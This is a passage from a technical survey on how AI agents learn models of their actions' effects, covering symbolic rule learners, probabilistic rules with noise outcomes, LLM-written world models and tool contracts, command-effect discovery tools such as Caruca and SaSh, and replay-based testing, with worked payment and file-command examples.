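Jansen and colleagues extend STRIPS to cover such cases. In their language, STRIPS+, a rule can refer to an unnamed object if the preconditions identify exactly one:

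```
mkdir n
  precondition:  current(z), not in(n, z)
  effect:        in(n, z)
```

Here z is the current folder. The program SYNTH learns these descriptions by adding conditions until only one object fits in each recorded state. It needs the states as input, though it can sometimes do without particular facts about them. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for instance, it can identify the blank as the cell without a tile.

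Such a description may be unique only by accident. In a problem with two rooms, SYNTH learned that the robot moves to the room it isn't in, which wouldn't identify a destination if there were more rooms. Similarly, a program trained on a test company with two administrators might learn a rule about "the other administrator".

*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) shows how to find some unnamed objects without seeing any states. Its program, SIFT+, adds guesses about facts that can hold for only one object at a time. In the log above, one guess would be that `cd d` makes d the current folder in place of the previous one. Once this guess passes the test, SIFT+ adds the current folder to the other commands as a hidden argument and repeats the test. The two `mkdir` commands now concern different folders, so the fact in(n, d) passes.

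This works because `cd` alone reveals the current folder. The command `cd ..`, which moves to the parent folder, creates a circular problem because the program needs the current folder to determine where the command leads, but can't determine the current folder without working out where earlier commands led. SIFT+ can't learn in such cases. SYNTH+, a more general version, can if the log records certain facts, in this case the parent of each folder and the current folder, which many terminals display before each command. A further variant, Local SYNTH+, accepts partial views of some facts, much as `ls` lists the contents of just one folder.

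| Program | What the traces contain | Main conditions for the proof | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | Actions that name every affected object | Every effect changes something | 14 problems, five traces of 25 to 800 actions each; 12 learned |
| SYNTH | Actions with some objects unnamed, plus states | The state identifies unnamed objects one at a time | 14 problems and four repeats with facts removed, one trace of 100 to 10,000 steps each; all learned |
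| SIFT+ | Actions with some objects unnamed | No circular dependencies; a way back to the start from every state | 14 problems, about 1,000 to 61,000 transitions each; all learned |
| SYNTH+ | As for SIFT+, plus all instances of certain facts | As for SIFT+, but observed facts can break a circle | Three problems, about 6,000 to 25,000 transitions each; all learned |
| Local SYNTH+ | As for SYNTH+, but some facts are visible only near the agent | As for SYNTH+ | No results reported |

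All these programs assume that every effect changes something, and each proof shows only that some sufficient set of traces exists. Permanent deletion violates the condition that there is always a way back to the start, but this doesn't necessarily prevent learning, since SIFT+ also succeeded on problems that violate that condition.

### Using failed commands

The programs above learn only from successful actions, but a log also contains failed ones. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on both kinds. The networks learned to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible.

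To connect these predictions to named facts, the researchers added artificial actions to the traces. Some set the facts at the start, and others are tests that succeed only if a particular fact is true. The Unix command `test -e report.txt` is a real example of such a test, since it succeeds only if the file exists. After training, the researchers had the network predict at each point which tests would succeed. They used these predictions to reconstruct the hidden states, then derived STRIPS rules from those states.

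The networks trained on 100,000 traces for each of five planning problems, in versions with up to about 100 facts. Those with two common designs classified nearly all the training traces correctly, but in the larger versions they got only 24% to 58% of longer traces entirely right. Planning with rules extracted from these same networks, using the short traces, still solved 98% to 100% of tasks. The networks had learned enough to recover the rules from them, but they couldn't apply the rules reliably over long sequences. A design that gives priority to the most recent relevant action largely removed this weakness.

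### Which software fits

All of these experiments used simulated planning problems with known rules. The closest match in software is a service with sessions, locks or logins, where a call's success depends on earlier calls. Cresswell and colleagues expected automatic logs of online transactions to be a good source of data.

Many ordinary commands violate the assumption that every effect changes something. On Unix, `cd` can enter the current folder, and a program can open the same file twice. SIFT would reject the fact that a file is open after a single log containing `open(a), open(a)`, even though that fact determines whether the program can write to the file.

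Changes that the log omits cause the same problem. Suppose the document service closes idle files after an hour. An agent opens a file, waits and opens it again, so the log again shows two openings in a row. This rules out the only correct guess in the earlier example, and the resulting model permits every call, including writing to a closed file. SAM learning prohibits more when it lacks evidence, but here bad evidence makes the model too permissive. Another user closing the file would cause the same error, unless the log covers all users.

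Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a guess only after several traces contradict it, but leave this to future work. Requiring several contradictions would help with rare errors, but not with a background process that regularly closes files. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) treats the states as hidden variables in a probabilistic model, and learns the action rules together with a model of how states produce images. Terminal output might replace the images, but a probabilistic model would still need a way to represent changes the agent didn't make.

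STRIPS+ can represent an action's effect on an object the action doesn't name only if the preconditions identify that object uniquely. Some actions don't meet this condition. The command `rm *.txt` may delete any number of files, and hidden workflows in business systems can change records that the agent's call neither names nor identifies.

The number of guesses also limits these methods. On a delivery problem with six kinds of action, SIFT+ had about 1.5 million guesses of its new type, and learning took 31 hours. SIFT's running time grows exponentially with the number of kinds of action, as Núñez-Molina and colleagues point out, and a command line has hundreds of kinds.

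## Learning effects that are uncertain

An agent can run the same command twice in what looks like the same state and get different results. The software may draw a random number, for example to name a temporary file. The result may depend on timing, such as whether a reply arrives before a deadline. Another user may have changed a record in the meantime, or a quota that the agent can't see may have run out. The algorithms described so far can't represent this variation, because their rules predict a single result for each state and action.

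### Chance and hidden facts

Much of the apparent randomness in software comes from hidden state. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the survival game Crafter so that its state includes the internal state of the random number generator. The same state and action then always lead to the same next state, although the game's zombies still seem to wander at random. A model could in theory predict every step, but it would have to reproduce the exact order in which the game updates its characters, because they all draw on one stream of random numbers. Khan and colleagues prefer a model that treats the movements as random and predicts how likely each one is.

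Other hidden facts are worth looking for. *Learning Probabilistic Relational Dynamics for Multiple Tasks* (Deshpande, Milch and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a robot gripper that picks up a block 70% of the time when the gripper is dry and 20% of the time when it is wet. If the gripper were wet half the time and a learner's vocabulary had no fact for wetness, the learner would find a success rate of 45%, which is wrong in both conditions. An agent relying on that rate would keep trying to pick up the block when it should dry the gripper.

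The distinction between chance and hidden facts also matters when an agent decides whether to repeat a call to an online service. Suppose it calls `pay(i)` to pay invoice i and gets no reply within 30 seconds. If the request never arrived, the agent should call again. But if the service paid the invoice and the network dropped the reply, a second call may pay the supplier twice. The outcome was a matter of chance before the call, but now the invoice is either paid or unpaid, and the agent can look up which. If payments wait in a queue, it should not check too soon, because a queued payment may still show as unpaid. Some services also let the caller attach a unique key to a request, and ignore repeats with the same key.

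The chance that a retry will succeed also depends on why the call timed out. Suppose one call in ten times out. If each call has its own 10% chance of failure, an immediate retry will get a reply 90% of the time. If the service is down for a tenth of every day, an immediate retry will almost certainly fail. Records of single calls spread over several weeks would show a 10% failure rate in both cases. Records of calls made in quick succession would differ, because an outage makes those calls fail together.

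### Rules with several outcomes

Planning researchers usually describe actions in a language called PDDL. *PPDDL1.0* (Younes and Littman, 2004) extends it to actions with random effects. In an example from *Extending PDDL to Model Stochastic Decision Processes* (Younes), an agent must be holding a coin to flip it. After the flip, the agent no longer holds the coin, which shows heads or tails with probability 0.5 each.

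In PPDDL, a person writes the rules and the probabilities. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, learn both from recorded states and actions. In their notation, slightly simplified, a rule for `pay` might be:

```
pay i
  context:   not paid(i)
  outcomes:  0.90  paid(i), confirmed(i)
             0.06  paid(i)
             0.03  no change
             0.01  noise
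```

The context specifies when the rule applies, and confirmed(i) means that the agent has received a confirmation. Each outcome is a set of changes that happen together, while all other facts stay the same. Ignoring the noise, nine calls in a hundred bring no confirmation, and in six of those nine the invoice has been paid. The rule therefore helps the agent decide whether to retry, since repeating an unconfirmed call without checking would risk a double payment two times out of three.

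As in STRIPS+, a rule can also refer to an object that the action doesn't name, such as the supplier who sent the invoice, as long as exactly one object fits the description.

The noise outcome stands for every change the other outcomes leave out. It has a probability but no list of effects. Pasula and colleagues introduced it because some results are too rare or too complicated to describe, such as all the ways a tall stack of blocks can fall over. They also added a default rule, which predicts either no change or noise, for situations that no other rule covers or that several rules cover at once.

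### Scoring and search

A longer list of rules and outcomes can always fit the traces better, so the learning program balances fit against size. It looks for the rule set R with the highest score:

S(R) = Σ log P(s′ | s, a) − α Σ size(r)

The first sum runs over all recorded steps and measures how probable the observed next states are under the rules. The second runs over the rules, and size(r) is the number of literals in rule r, including those in its references and outcomes. Pasula and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their experiments.

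The noise outcome doesn't predict any particular state, so when no other outcome can explain a step, the program multiplies the probability of noise by a small constant, p_min, which was one in ten million in the experiments. With logarithms to base 10, the penalty for each such step is 7 points larger than it would be under an explicit outcome with the same probability.

The program runs three searches, one inside another:

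- The outer search looks for a good set of rules. It begins with only the default rule, so that every change counts as noise. It then tries eleven kinds of edit, such as adding a rule for an unexplained step, dropping a condition or adding a reference, and keeps whichever edit raises the score most.
- The middle search takes a rule without outcomes and fills them in. It begins with one outcome for every distinct set of changes in the traces, then tries combining outcomes or removing them.
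- The inner search finds the best probabilities for a given list of outcomes. If each step fits only one outcome, these are just the observed frequencies.

Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The search may therefore stop at a set that isn't the best.

Suppose a company makes 100 `pay` calls in a test copy of its payment system, each on an unpaid invoice, and records the full state before and after each call. The service pays and confirms in 90 calls, pays without confirming in six, and changes nothing in three. In the last call, it pays and confirms but also blanks the supplier's record, which makes 20 facts false.

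| Rules for `pay` | Fit (log-likelihood) | Literals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule only | −684.9 | 0 | −684.9 |
| Confirmed payment; everything else is noise | −84.1 | 2 | −85.1 |
| Confirmed payment, unconfirmed payment, no change; the accident is noise | −25.0 | 3 | −26.5 |
| The same, with the accident as a fourth outcome | −18.0 | 26 | −31.0 |

Describing the accident improves the fit by 7 points. But it takes 23 more literals, one to refer to the supplier and 22 to describe the changes, and the penalty for them is 11.5 points. The program therefore treats the accident as noise.

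The highest-scoring rule also has no context. Every invoice in the traces was unpaid before the call, so adding the condition "not paid(i)" would lower the score by half a point without improving the fit. So the rule also covers a second call on a paid invoice, which no trace contains, and predicts only that the invoice will stay paid. SAM learning would keep the condition, because no call has succeeded without it. The stricter rule would be better for an agent deciding whether to retry after a timeout.

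### The simulated blocks world

Pasula and colleagues tested their program in a simulation with realistic physics, where an unreliable robotic gripper moves blocks of different sizes and stacks may topple. The program started with little more than which object rests on which. It also searched for new concepts it could build from this, such as the height of a stack, and kept those that proved useful in rules.

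Nobody had written down the true rules of this world, so the researchers judged the learned rules by how well a planning program could use them to build high stacks. Doing nothing earned an average reward of 9.2, and a person directing the gripper earned 16.2. With the full method, the planning program's reward was close to the person's. Without noise outcomes, it did about as well as doing nothing, because the learner had to fit rules to every tumble in the training data and overfitted to those accidents. Removing concepts such as height lowered the reward to the same level. Without references to unnamed objects, the rules were so noisy that the planning program didn't try to act.

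Some of the learned rules predict side effects. When the gripper tries to pick up a small block that rests on another, the model predicts an 80% chance that the gripper will lift both, a 10% chance that it will lift only the intended block, and a 10% chance that it will lift the intended block and knock the other onto the table. Other rules are much less specific. For example, the rule for putting a block on a stack with a small block on top assigns a 22% probability to noise, meaning outcomes the rule doesn't describe.

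The simulator gave the program a complete and correct description of every state. Pasula and colleagues say that assuming such descriptions is indefensible in the long run. They also chose the starting states so that about half the actions had a chance of changing something. An agent's own logs would contain far fewer informative cases.

### Rare changes and the noise outcome

The blocks-world results show that ignoring some changes can make a model more useful on average. For an agent that must avoid side effects, however, the ignored changes may be the ones that matter. The score does not measure harm, and the program is more likely to leave out large accidents because they take more literals to describe. If the service had merely marked the supplier as inactive, the extra outcome would have taken four literals, which would have subtracted 2 points from the score against the same gain of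 7, so the program would have included it. With these settings, the program will describe a single accident only if that takes at most 14 literals, so it would include a small mishap but leave out the loss of a whole record.

A second identical accident would double the gain to 14 points and make the description worthwhile. But an accident that affects different facts each time would need a separate outcome for each version, and might still be treated as noise however often it happened. A smaller p_min would increase the penalty for noise and lead the program to describe more of the rare changes, at the risk of fitting accidents that never recur.

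The model does at least record that something unexplained happens 1% of the time, and an agent can treat this as a reason for caution. The planning program of Pasula and colleagues does this crudely. When it samples a noise outcome, it leaves the state unchanged but multiplies its value by 0.75. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (Lang and Toussaint, 2010) goes further. Two of its planning methods discard actions that only the default rule covers, since doing nothing has the same predicted result without the penalty.

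This caution is too weak in the payment example. A 1% chance of noise lowers the value of the predicted result by only about a quarter of a percent. A stricter limit on noise would not solve the problem, because the amount of noise doesn't measure how harmful the unexplained changes are. A harmless call that updates several unpredictable counters might have 30% noise, and the agent would avoid it but keep using `pay`. Pasula and colleagues acknowledge that the value of noise should depend on the goal, since a falling tower is bad for an agent that wants a tall stack but useful for one that wants every block on the table. They leave learning such values to future work.

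Although the accident is missing from the model, the traces still show which 20 facts changed. A developer could list every step that the model treats as noise, look for harmful changes, and add an outcome for them to the model regardless of the score.

Robotics researchers have tried to automate part of this. In *Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2014) have a robot analyze dead ends, which are states from which it can no longer reach its goal, and form hypotheses about their causes. *Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning* (2015) describes a method for identifying dangerous effects, such as breaking an object, and excluding the actions that cause them from later plans. But many side effects in software don't create a dead end. The blanked supplier record wouldn't stop the agent from paying the invoice, so a search for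 the causes of dead ends would miss it.

### Guarantees when effects are random

*Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) extends SAM learning to actions with random effects. One of SAM learning's three elimination rules no longer works in this setting, because a fact that is false after an action may still be a possible effect that did not occur this time. No learner can then guarantee that every prediction is exactly right, so the paper's algorithm, SAM+, gives each effect a range of probabilities.

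If a fact was false before n recorded uses of an action and became true in k of them, the range is

k/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong. In the payment example, 91 of the 100 calls led to a confirmation. With δ at 0.05, the true probability lies between 77% and 100%. An effect that has never occurred also gets a range, here from 0 to 3%, so the model doesn't rule out rare accidents merely because they are absent from the traces. A planning program can then choose the plan whose worst-case chance of success is highest. SAM+ keeps the strict preconditions of SAM learning, so it would permit a second payment only once the agent has established that the invoice is unpaid.

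However, SAM+ assumes that an action's effects occur independently of one another, and payment and confirmation are dependent. Because the service paid in 97 of the 100 calls, the model would give an unconfirmed invoice a 97% chance of having been paid, although the estimate from the traces is about 67%. It would also treat the losses of the 20 facts as independent events, which would almost never happen together.

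*Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) removes this assumption. Its algorithm learns a short list of possible outcomes for each action, and each outcome can change any number of facts together, as in the rules of Pasula and colleagues. It allows an action only in states where the model is accurate. If the number of outcomes per action has a fixed limit, the time and the number of traces it needs grow only polynomially.

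### Small programs with weights

Two systems from 2025 replace logical rules with short Python programs written by a language model. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, apply the idea to Atari video games. Each program predicts one aspect of the next moment, for example that the player moves left at a certain speed when the left button is pressed. The language model writes ordinary programs without probabilities, and the system adds some probability for every other value. It then combines the predictions:

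P(next observation) ∝ Π Pᵢ(next observation)^θᵢ

The weight θᵢ determines how much program i counts. The system chooses the weights that best fit the recorded play and deletes programs whose weights are close to zero.

The programs can use the entire history of observations and actions, which helps when some facts are hidden. One program might use how long a character has been falling to predict whether it will die on landing. A program for an online service could predict another timeout because the last three calls timed out, without explicitly representing an outage.

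Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that, in the game Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the next observation entirely correctly in 31% of random test frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes a single program without probabilities. They also found that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness. Adding constraints that exclude physically impossible scenes raised accuracy only from 30% to 31%, but increased the number of successful plans from two to five out of nine.

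Khan and colleagues' system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of Crafter, without goals or rewards. A language model explores by controlling the player. Afterwards, the system compares each state with the next and prompts a language model to write a law, with a precondition and an effect, for every type of change. It then fits a weight to each law, which reduces the influence of incorrect laws. Khan and colleagues chose Python for the laws because language models write it much better than probabilistic PDDL.

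To test the learned laws, the researchers mixed each true next state with several that break the game's rules, such as one in which the player makes a tool without the materials. OneLife ranked the true state first in 18.7% of cases, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's method of fitting weights and 8.5% for random guessing. WorldCoder, which assumes that nothing is random, never ranked it first. OneLife also identified the better of two plans in all three planning tests, but its ranking accuracy is far too low for checking an agent's actions.

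Both systems assume that different parts of the next state are independent given the current state or history, so they would misjudge an unconfirmed payment in the same way as SAM+. They may also leave out rare accidents. OneLife would prompt the language model for a law to explain the blanked supplier record, even after a single case and however many facts changed. But if that law blanked the record after every payment, the other 99 calls would contradict it, and its weight would probably fall to almost nothing. The law would have to include the probability that the record survives.

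OneLife also encourages the language model to propose laws it hasn't observed, such as recipes for other tools. A language model could therefore propose a side effect that appears in no trace, perhaps because its training data described similar software. The traces can't confirm or refute such a law if its precondition never held in them.

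## Having a language model write the effect model

Some systems have a language model write the whole effect model, either as planning rules in PDDL or as program code, while PoE-World and OneLife combine many small programs that a language model proposes. Khan and colleagues trace the PDDL approach to Guan and colleagues (2023). WorldCoder (2024), an early system that uses program code, revises its program when the program conflicts with experience. Because language models can write plausible but false rules, most of these systems test each proposal and ask for corrections.

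### From manual to tested rule

The usual process has five steps:

1. A developer collects evidence about an action, such as its name, its manual page and some traces.
2. The language model writes candidate rules or a program.
3. Software translates the candidate's terms into a fixed vocabulary and rejects anything malformed. Program code needs no translation if it uses the same format for states as the traces.
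4. Software replays the traces. It gives the candidate each recorded state and action, and compares the predicted next state with the recorded one.
5. The language model receives the mismatches and writes a new version, which goes through the same tests.

Suppose a language model reads the manual page for `mv` and writes this Python function, where `files` links each path to its contents:

```
def mv(files, folders, f, d):
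    target = d + "/" + f if d in folders else d
    files[target] = files.pop(f)
```

The first line of the body computes the destination, and the second moves the contents there. The function is right in all four cases of `mv report.txt archive` considered earlier. It needs no special rule for overwriting, because storing new contents under a path replaces the old ones. But suppose that in one trace, `archive` contains a folder named `report.txt`. `mv` does not replace a folder with a file, but the function predicts that the report will move. Given this mismatch, the language model can add a check for this case.

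The replay has to compare states as well as outputs. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) repeated 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They found four cases in which the outputs and test verdicts matched but the stored data differed. In one, an identical call returned a matching response but changed the database differently. Giving both runs the same random numbers removed the difference.

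Documentation can be wrong too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Some tools' descriptions don't match their code, possibly because the descriptions are outdated or incomplete.

If there are no traces to replay, a developer can at least compare two models written separately. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) does this with company manuals, such as one that requires employees to check the warehouse before ordering new hardware. A language model writes a set of checks for an agent's tool calls and, independently, a model of the procedure's states and actions. A logic solver then searches for sequences of calls on which the two disagree, and the system uses those sequences to correct the checks and the model. This process produced 285 test tasks, some from manuals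 of more than 50 pages. But both versions come from the same manual, so the comparison can't reveal an effect that the manual omits.

### Contracts for 100 tools

In June 2026, Babu and Iyer measured how much each kind of evidence helps. They created 100 artificial tools for calendars, email, files and other purposes, and a correct contract for each. Each contract lists the variables the tool requires and produces, a risk label (such as low, medium or high) and, optionally, a cost. Some tools were decoys, such as near-duplicates of the right tool.

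Language models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta then wrote contracts from different amounts of evidence. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

| Evidence | Required variables (F1) | Produced variables (F1) | Correct risk label | Exact contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% | 44% |
| The same, plus input and output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% | 54% |
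| The same, plus short documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% | 51% |
| Documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | not given | 77% |
| Documentation and traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | not given | 74% |

The first four rows are averages over several models, while the last two give results for the strongest models, so traces may not account for the whole improvement.

The input format is nearly enough for the models to predict a tool's preconditions, presumably because it lists what the tool needs. Their predictions of effects became less accurate as they got more documentation. This may be because they described what a person would see instead of what the next tool needs. For example, several models wrote that a calendar search tool produces a list of events, but the next tool needs the identifier of one particular event. In a trace, this identifier appears in the state.

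Babu and Iyer then used the contracts to choose tools. Given the current state and the goal, a filter hides every tool except those needed next. They tested the filter on 283 steps from correct solutions. With the contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps and no tool in 7.8%. With contracts based on traces, it always showed exactly the right tool, whether or not the model had also seen documentation.

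In the final test, four models attempted 102 multi-step tasks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Lite.

| Tools shown to the agent | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.775 | 26,172 |
| Five, chosen by keyword | 0.620 | 4,482 |
| One, chosen with the correct contracts | 0.990 | 2,532 |
| One, chosen with the learned contracts | 0.980 | 2,528 |

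The difference between 0.990 and 0.980 comes entirely from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose success rate fell from 96% to 92%. The averages exclude a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, which failed almost every task even with the correct contracts.

These results show that learned contracts can put tools in the right order. They provide little evidence about side effects, because the contracts can hardly represent them. A contract lists the variables a tool produces, but not the variables it deletes or any conditional effects. A tool for deleting an event could "produce" a variable meaning that the event is gone. But the contract can't cancel the event's identifier, so it gives the filter no basis for ruling out a tool that updates the same event, even though that tool will no longer work.

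The variables mostly describe what the agent has obtained so far, such as an event identifier or the text of a document, and not the whole calendar or disk. A tool that moves a file would have the same contract whether or not it overwrites an older version. Only the risk label could reflect this difference, but each tool has just one label, and in the first four rows of the table it is wrong about a third of the time.

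The tests would not have revealed such errors, because the tools were simulations with prepared outputs and the traces came mainly from successful solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. Babu and Iyer don't report keeping the tasks that supplied traces separate from the test tasks. They acknowledge that real traces may lack rare but important behavior, and recommend that people review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share things. Their format could include a delete list, based on the recorded states before and after each call. However, *GIST-CMTF* (2026), which builds on this work, still lists only required and produced variables.

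### Running commands to find their effects

*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model only to extract a Unix command's syntax from its manual page. This syntax covers the command's flags and options, and whether each argument is a path, a number or something else. Caruca finds the command's effects by running it. The tests used GPT-4o.

Take `rm`, which deletes files. Caruca combines up to four flags with different kinds of path, which may lead to a file, an empty folder, a folder with one item in it, or nothing. It sets up each situation in a sandbox, runs the command and compares the files before and after. It sorts the differences into seven kinds:

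- a file created, modified or removed
- a folder created or removed
- a file replaced with a folder, or a folder with a file

Caruca also records the command's requests to the operating system, which show what the command reads. The situation before the run becomes the precondition, and the observed changes become the effects. Because `rm` has many flags, this takes 8,749,056 combinations. Under the resulting rules, for example, `rm` without flags deletes a file, and `rm -r -f` leaves nothing at the path, whether the path held a file, a folder or nothing before.

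Caruca records the deletions and replacements that happen in its tests, whether or not the manual mentions them. It also detects a conditional effect if its tests include the condition. The tests for `mv report.txt archive` include a case where `archive` is an existing file, so Caruca would observe that `mv` overwrites it. If `archive` is instead a folder containing an older `report.txt`, `mv` overwrites the older report, but Caruca would discover this only if the one item in its test folder had the same name as the file it moves.

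Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's results with hand-written specifications for 60 commands and found them correct for all but `git`, which needs a kind of folder that Caruca doesn't create. Most of these specifications are used to make scripts run faster, and describe properties such as whether a command can process parts of its input separately. The best evidence about effects is that Caruca matched all 18 specifications for Shseer, a program that looks for file-system bugs in scripts. Caruca also revealed mistakes in hand-written specifications, such as one that treats `grep` as handling each line independently, which is false for `grep -c` because it counts matching lines.

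The language model described the syntax of 116 out of 120 commands perfectly. Its mistakes included leaving out three options of `sort`, which Caruca would therefore never test.

To measure how much real use the tests cover, the researchers collected 666,468 commands from scripts on GitHub. Caruca had run 10% of them exactly. Coverage rises to 97.8% if differences in file names, numbers, other text and the number of arguments are ignored. But the other text can greatly change what a command does. For instance, `xargs` runs whatever command its arguments name. If differences in other text are ignored only for commands such as `echo` and `grep`, coverage is about 35%.

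Caruca also ignores environment variables, which are settings that can alter what a command does. With at most two flags, it can finish 103 of the 120 commands within an hour each, but the image converter `convert` would take about 99 hours. The seven kinds of change it covers all concern files and folders, so it would leave out an email sent or a record deleted on another computer.

### Rules learned from interaction

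A language model can also revise rules as an agent acts. In *PSALM-V* (2025), the agent tries a plan in a game or simulated household, and the system detects failures, such as an action that changes nothing. Because these environments don't report why an action failed, a language model predicts what the error message would have been, for example that a precondition was false, and uses that prediction to correct the PDDL rules.

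Most tests of PDDL written by language models still use planning puzzles. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (November 2026) uses ten puzzles from a planning competition. These have small vocabularies, and language models may have seen their rules in training. PDDL also becomes unwieldy for larger environments, and Khan and colleagues found that descriptions of their survival game grew too large to be practical.

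Program code has given strong results even when the language model is given only traces. In *Trace2ST* (November 2026), a language model reconstructs programs that control industrial machines from recordings of the controllers' inputs and outputs. Of 47 reconstructed programs, 40 reproduced the recording exactly at the first check, and 43 did so within three checks. On new recordings, the programs agreed with the real controllers 94% of the time on average. In an earlier trial, the original program had a 1.5-second timer, but the recording gave only a minimum duration for it. The language model set it to one second, which fitted that recording but was wrong on new ones.

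### Rare rules and replay

A program can therefore pass every replay and still lack a rule that matters. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied this with a small chess-like game. He added a rule that if a game reaches 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of those between competent players. He then gave GPT-5.4 mini the other rules and recordings of about 40 random games, and had it write a program that predicts each move's result.

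If a rule matters in a fraction r of recorded runs, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is

(1 − r)^N

Here that is 0.975^40, or about 36%. In the experiment, 9 of 20 programs reproduced their recordings perfectly, and all 9 had recordings in which the extra rule never mattered. A planning program using these models scored 34.5% against an opponent with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. With the true rules on both sides, the score was 49.9%. In another version of the experiment, a model without the rule was still correct on more than 98% of the states the planner visited, because leaving out one decisive rule barely lowers accuracy averaged over all states.

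In 10 of the 20 cases, the recordings did contain games decided by the missing rule. Replay correctly rejected the programs in those cases, but GPT-5.4 mini didn't work out the rule in the five attempts allowed. When the model received the complete rules at the start, all 20 programs passed. Aguilar Martín concludes that the GPT-5 models he tested translate rules they are given and don't infer missing ones. *Trace2ST* suggests that this doesn't hold for all models and tasks, since its controllers came with no stated rules.

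The same formula applies to the payment service in the previous section, which blanked a supplier's record in one call out of 100. If that is the true rate, 100 recorded calls have a 37% chance of containing no such accident. It takes about 300 calls to bring that chance below 5%. Recordings can also make an event look rarer than it is in use. Tests of `mv` that always start with fresh folders will never show overwriting, but an agent that files a report under the same name every week will overwrite last week's report each time. It helps to record the actions the agent is likely to take, in the kinds of state where it will take them.

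### Is a written program necessary?

A capable agent may do well with plain notes about how its environment works. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tests this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must discover what each action does without instructions. Four versions of a coding agent played each game. The first kept only written notes, though it could run short scripts. The second also had to maintain a program that models the game. The third had to simplify this program regularly as well, and the fourth also had to make it reproduce every recorded screen exactly. Agents scored higher for completing more levels and for using fewer actions compared with people.

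| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and replayed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92 | – | – | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96 | – | – | 99 |

Replay gave the best score every time, but using a better model or more reasoning usually helped more than adding replay. With GPT-5.5, the agent did worse when it was required to write a program without replay than when it used notes alone. Replay also used about two to three times as many tokens as notes. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with notes completed all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than people needed.

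The comparison is rough. Each version played each game once, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so their training data may have included the games. The replay version also received templates and other helper programs. On one game, the replay version scored 5 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, while the version with notes scored 91. The games also let the player restart a level after a mistake and show much of the state on screen. An agent that deletes the wrong database may have neither advantage. Notes can guide its next action, but a program can't run them against a set of recordings to find the cases they miss.

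### Written models and neural predictors

A language model can also predict each next state directly, without writing any rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, points out that when the effect model is program code, the language model only has to write the program, and a computer then runs it and gets the same answer every time. This consistency matters most over long sequences, where each prediction is the starting point for the next.

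*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (September 2026) compares the two approaches in a small simulated software project with a backlog of work, technical debt and bugs. The program, which a language model wrote from stated rules, predicted all 20 steps exactly. A language model predicting one step at a time made its first error after 2.3 steps on average and never completed the 20 steps without an error. The program had an advantage because somebody could state all the rules in advance.

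Written rules also let other software check for problems before anything runs. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes SaSh, a program that does this for shell scripts. For each path, SaSh tracks whether there is a file, a folder or nothing, and whether any command has read the file. Given `mv a x.txt` followed by `mv b x.txt`, it applies the rule for `mv` twice and finds that the second command destroys a file no command has read. This is the kind of loss described earlier, where an agent knows each rule but fails to combine them.

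SaSh found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts and gave no false alarms on the corrected versions. One of the bugs, in a 2015 updater for the game store Steam, could delete every file the user was allowed to change. A widely used checker that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text found 42 bugs. Experts wrote SaSh's rules by hand. The Atlas group's *Improving the Robustness of Modern Software Systems* presents Caruca as a way to extend such analyses to more commands.

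SaSh assumes that a command without a rule changes nothing, so it would give no warning about an unfamiliar command that erases a disk. It also doesn't represent what files contain, so it predicts the same state whether a script writes the correct password or a wrong one to a settings file. A language model that predicts in ordinary text could mention the wrong password. Program code could represent it too, but replay would test that prediction only if the recordings included the file's contents.

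## Training language models to predict the next observation

A language world model is a language model used as the effect model. It takes a description of the environment, the actions and observations so far, and a candidate action, and predicts, in text, what the environment would return. Ordinary agent logs are enough to train one, because each step pairs an action with the observation that followed.

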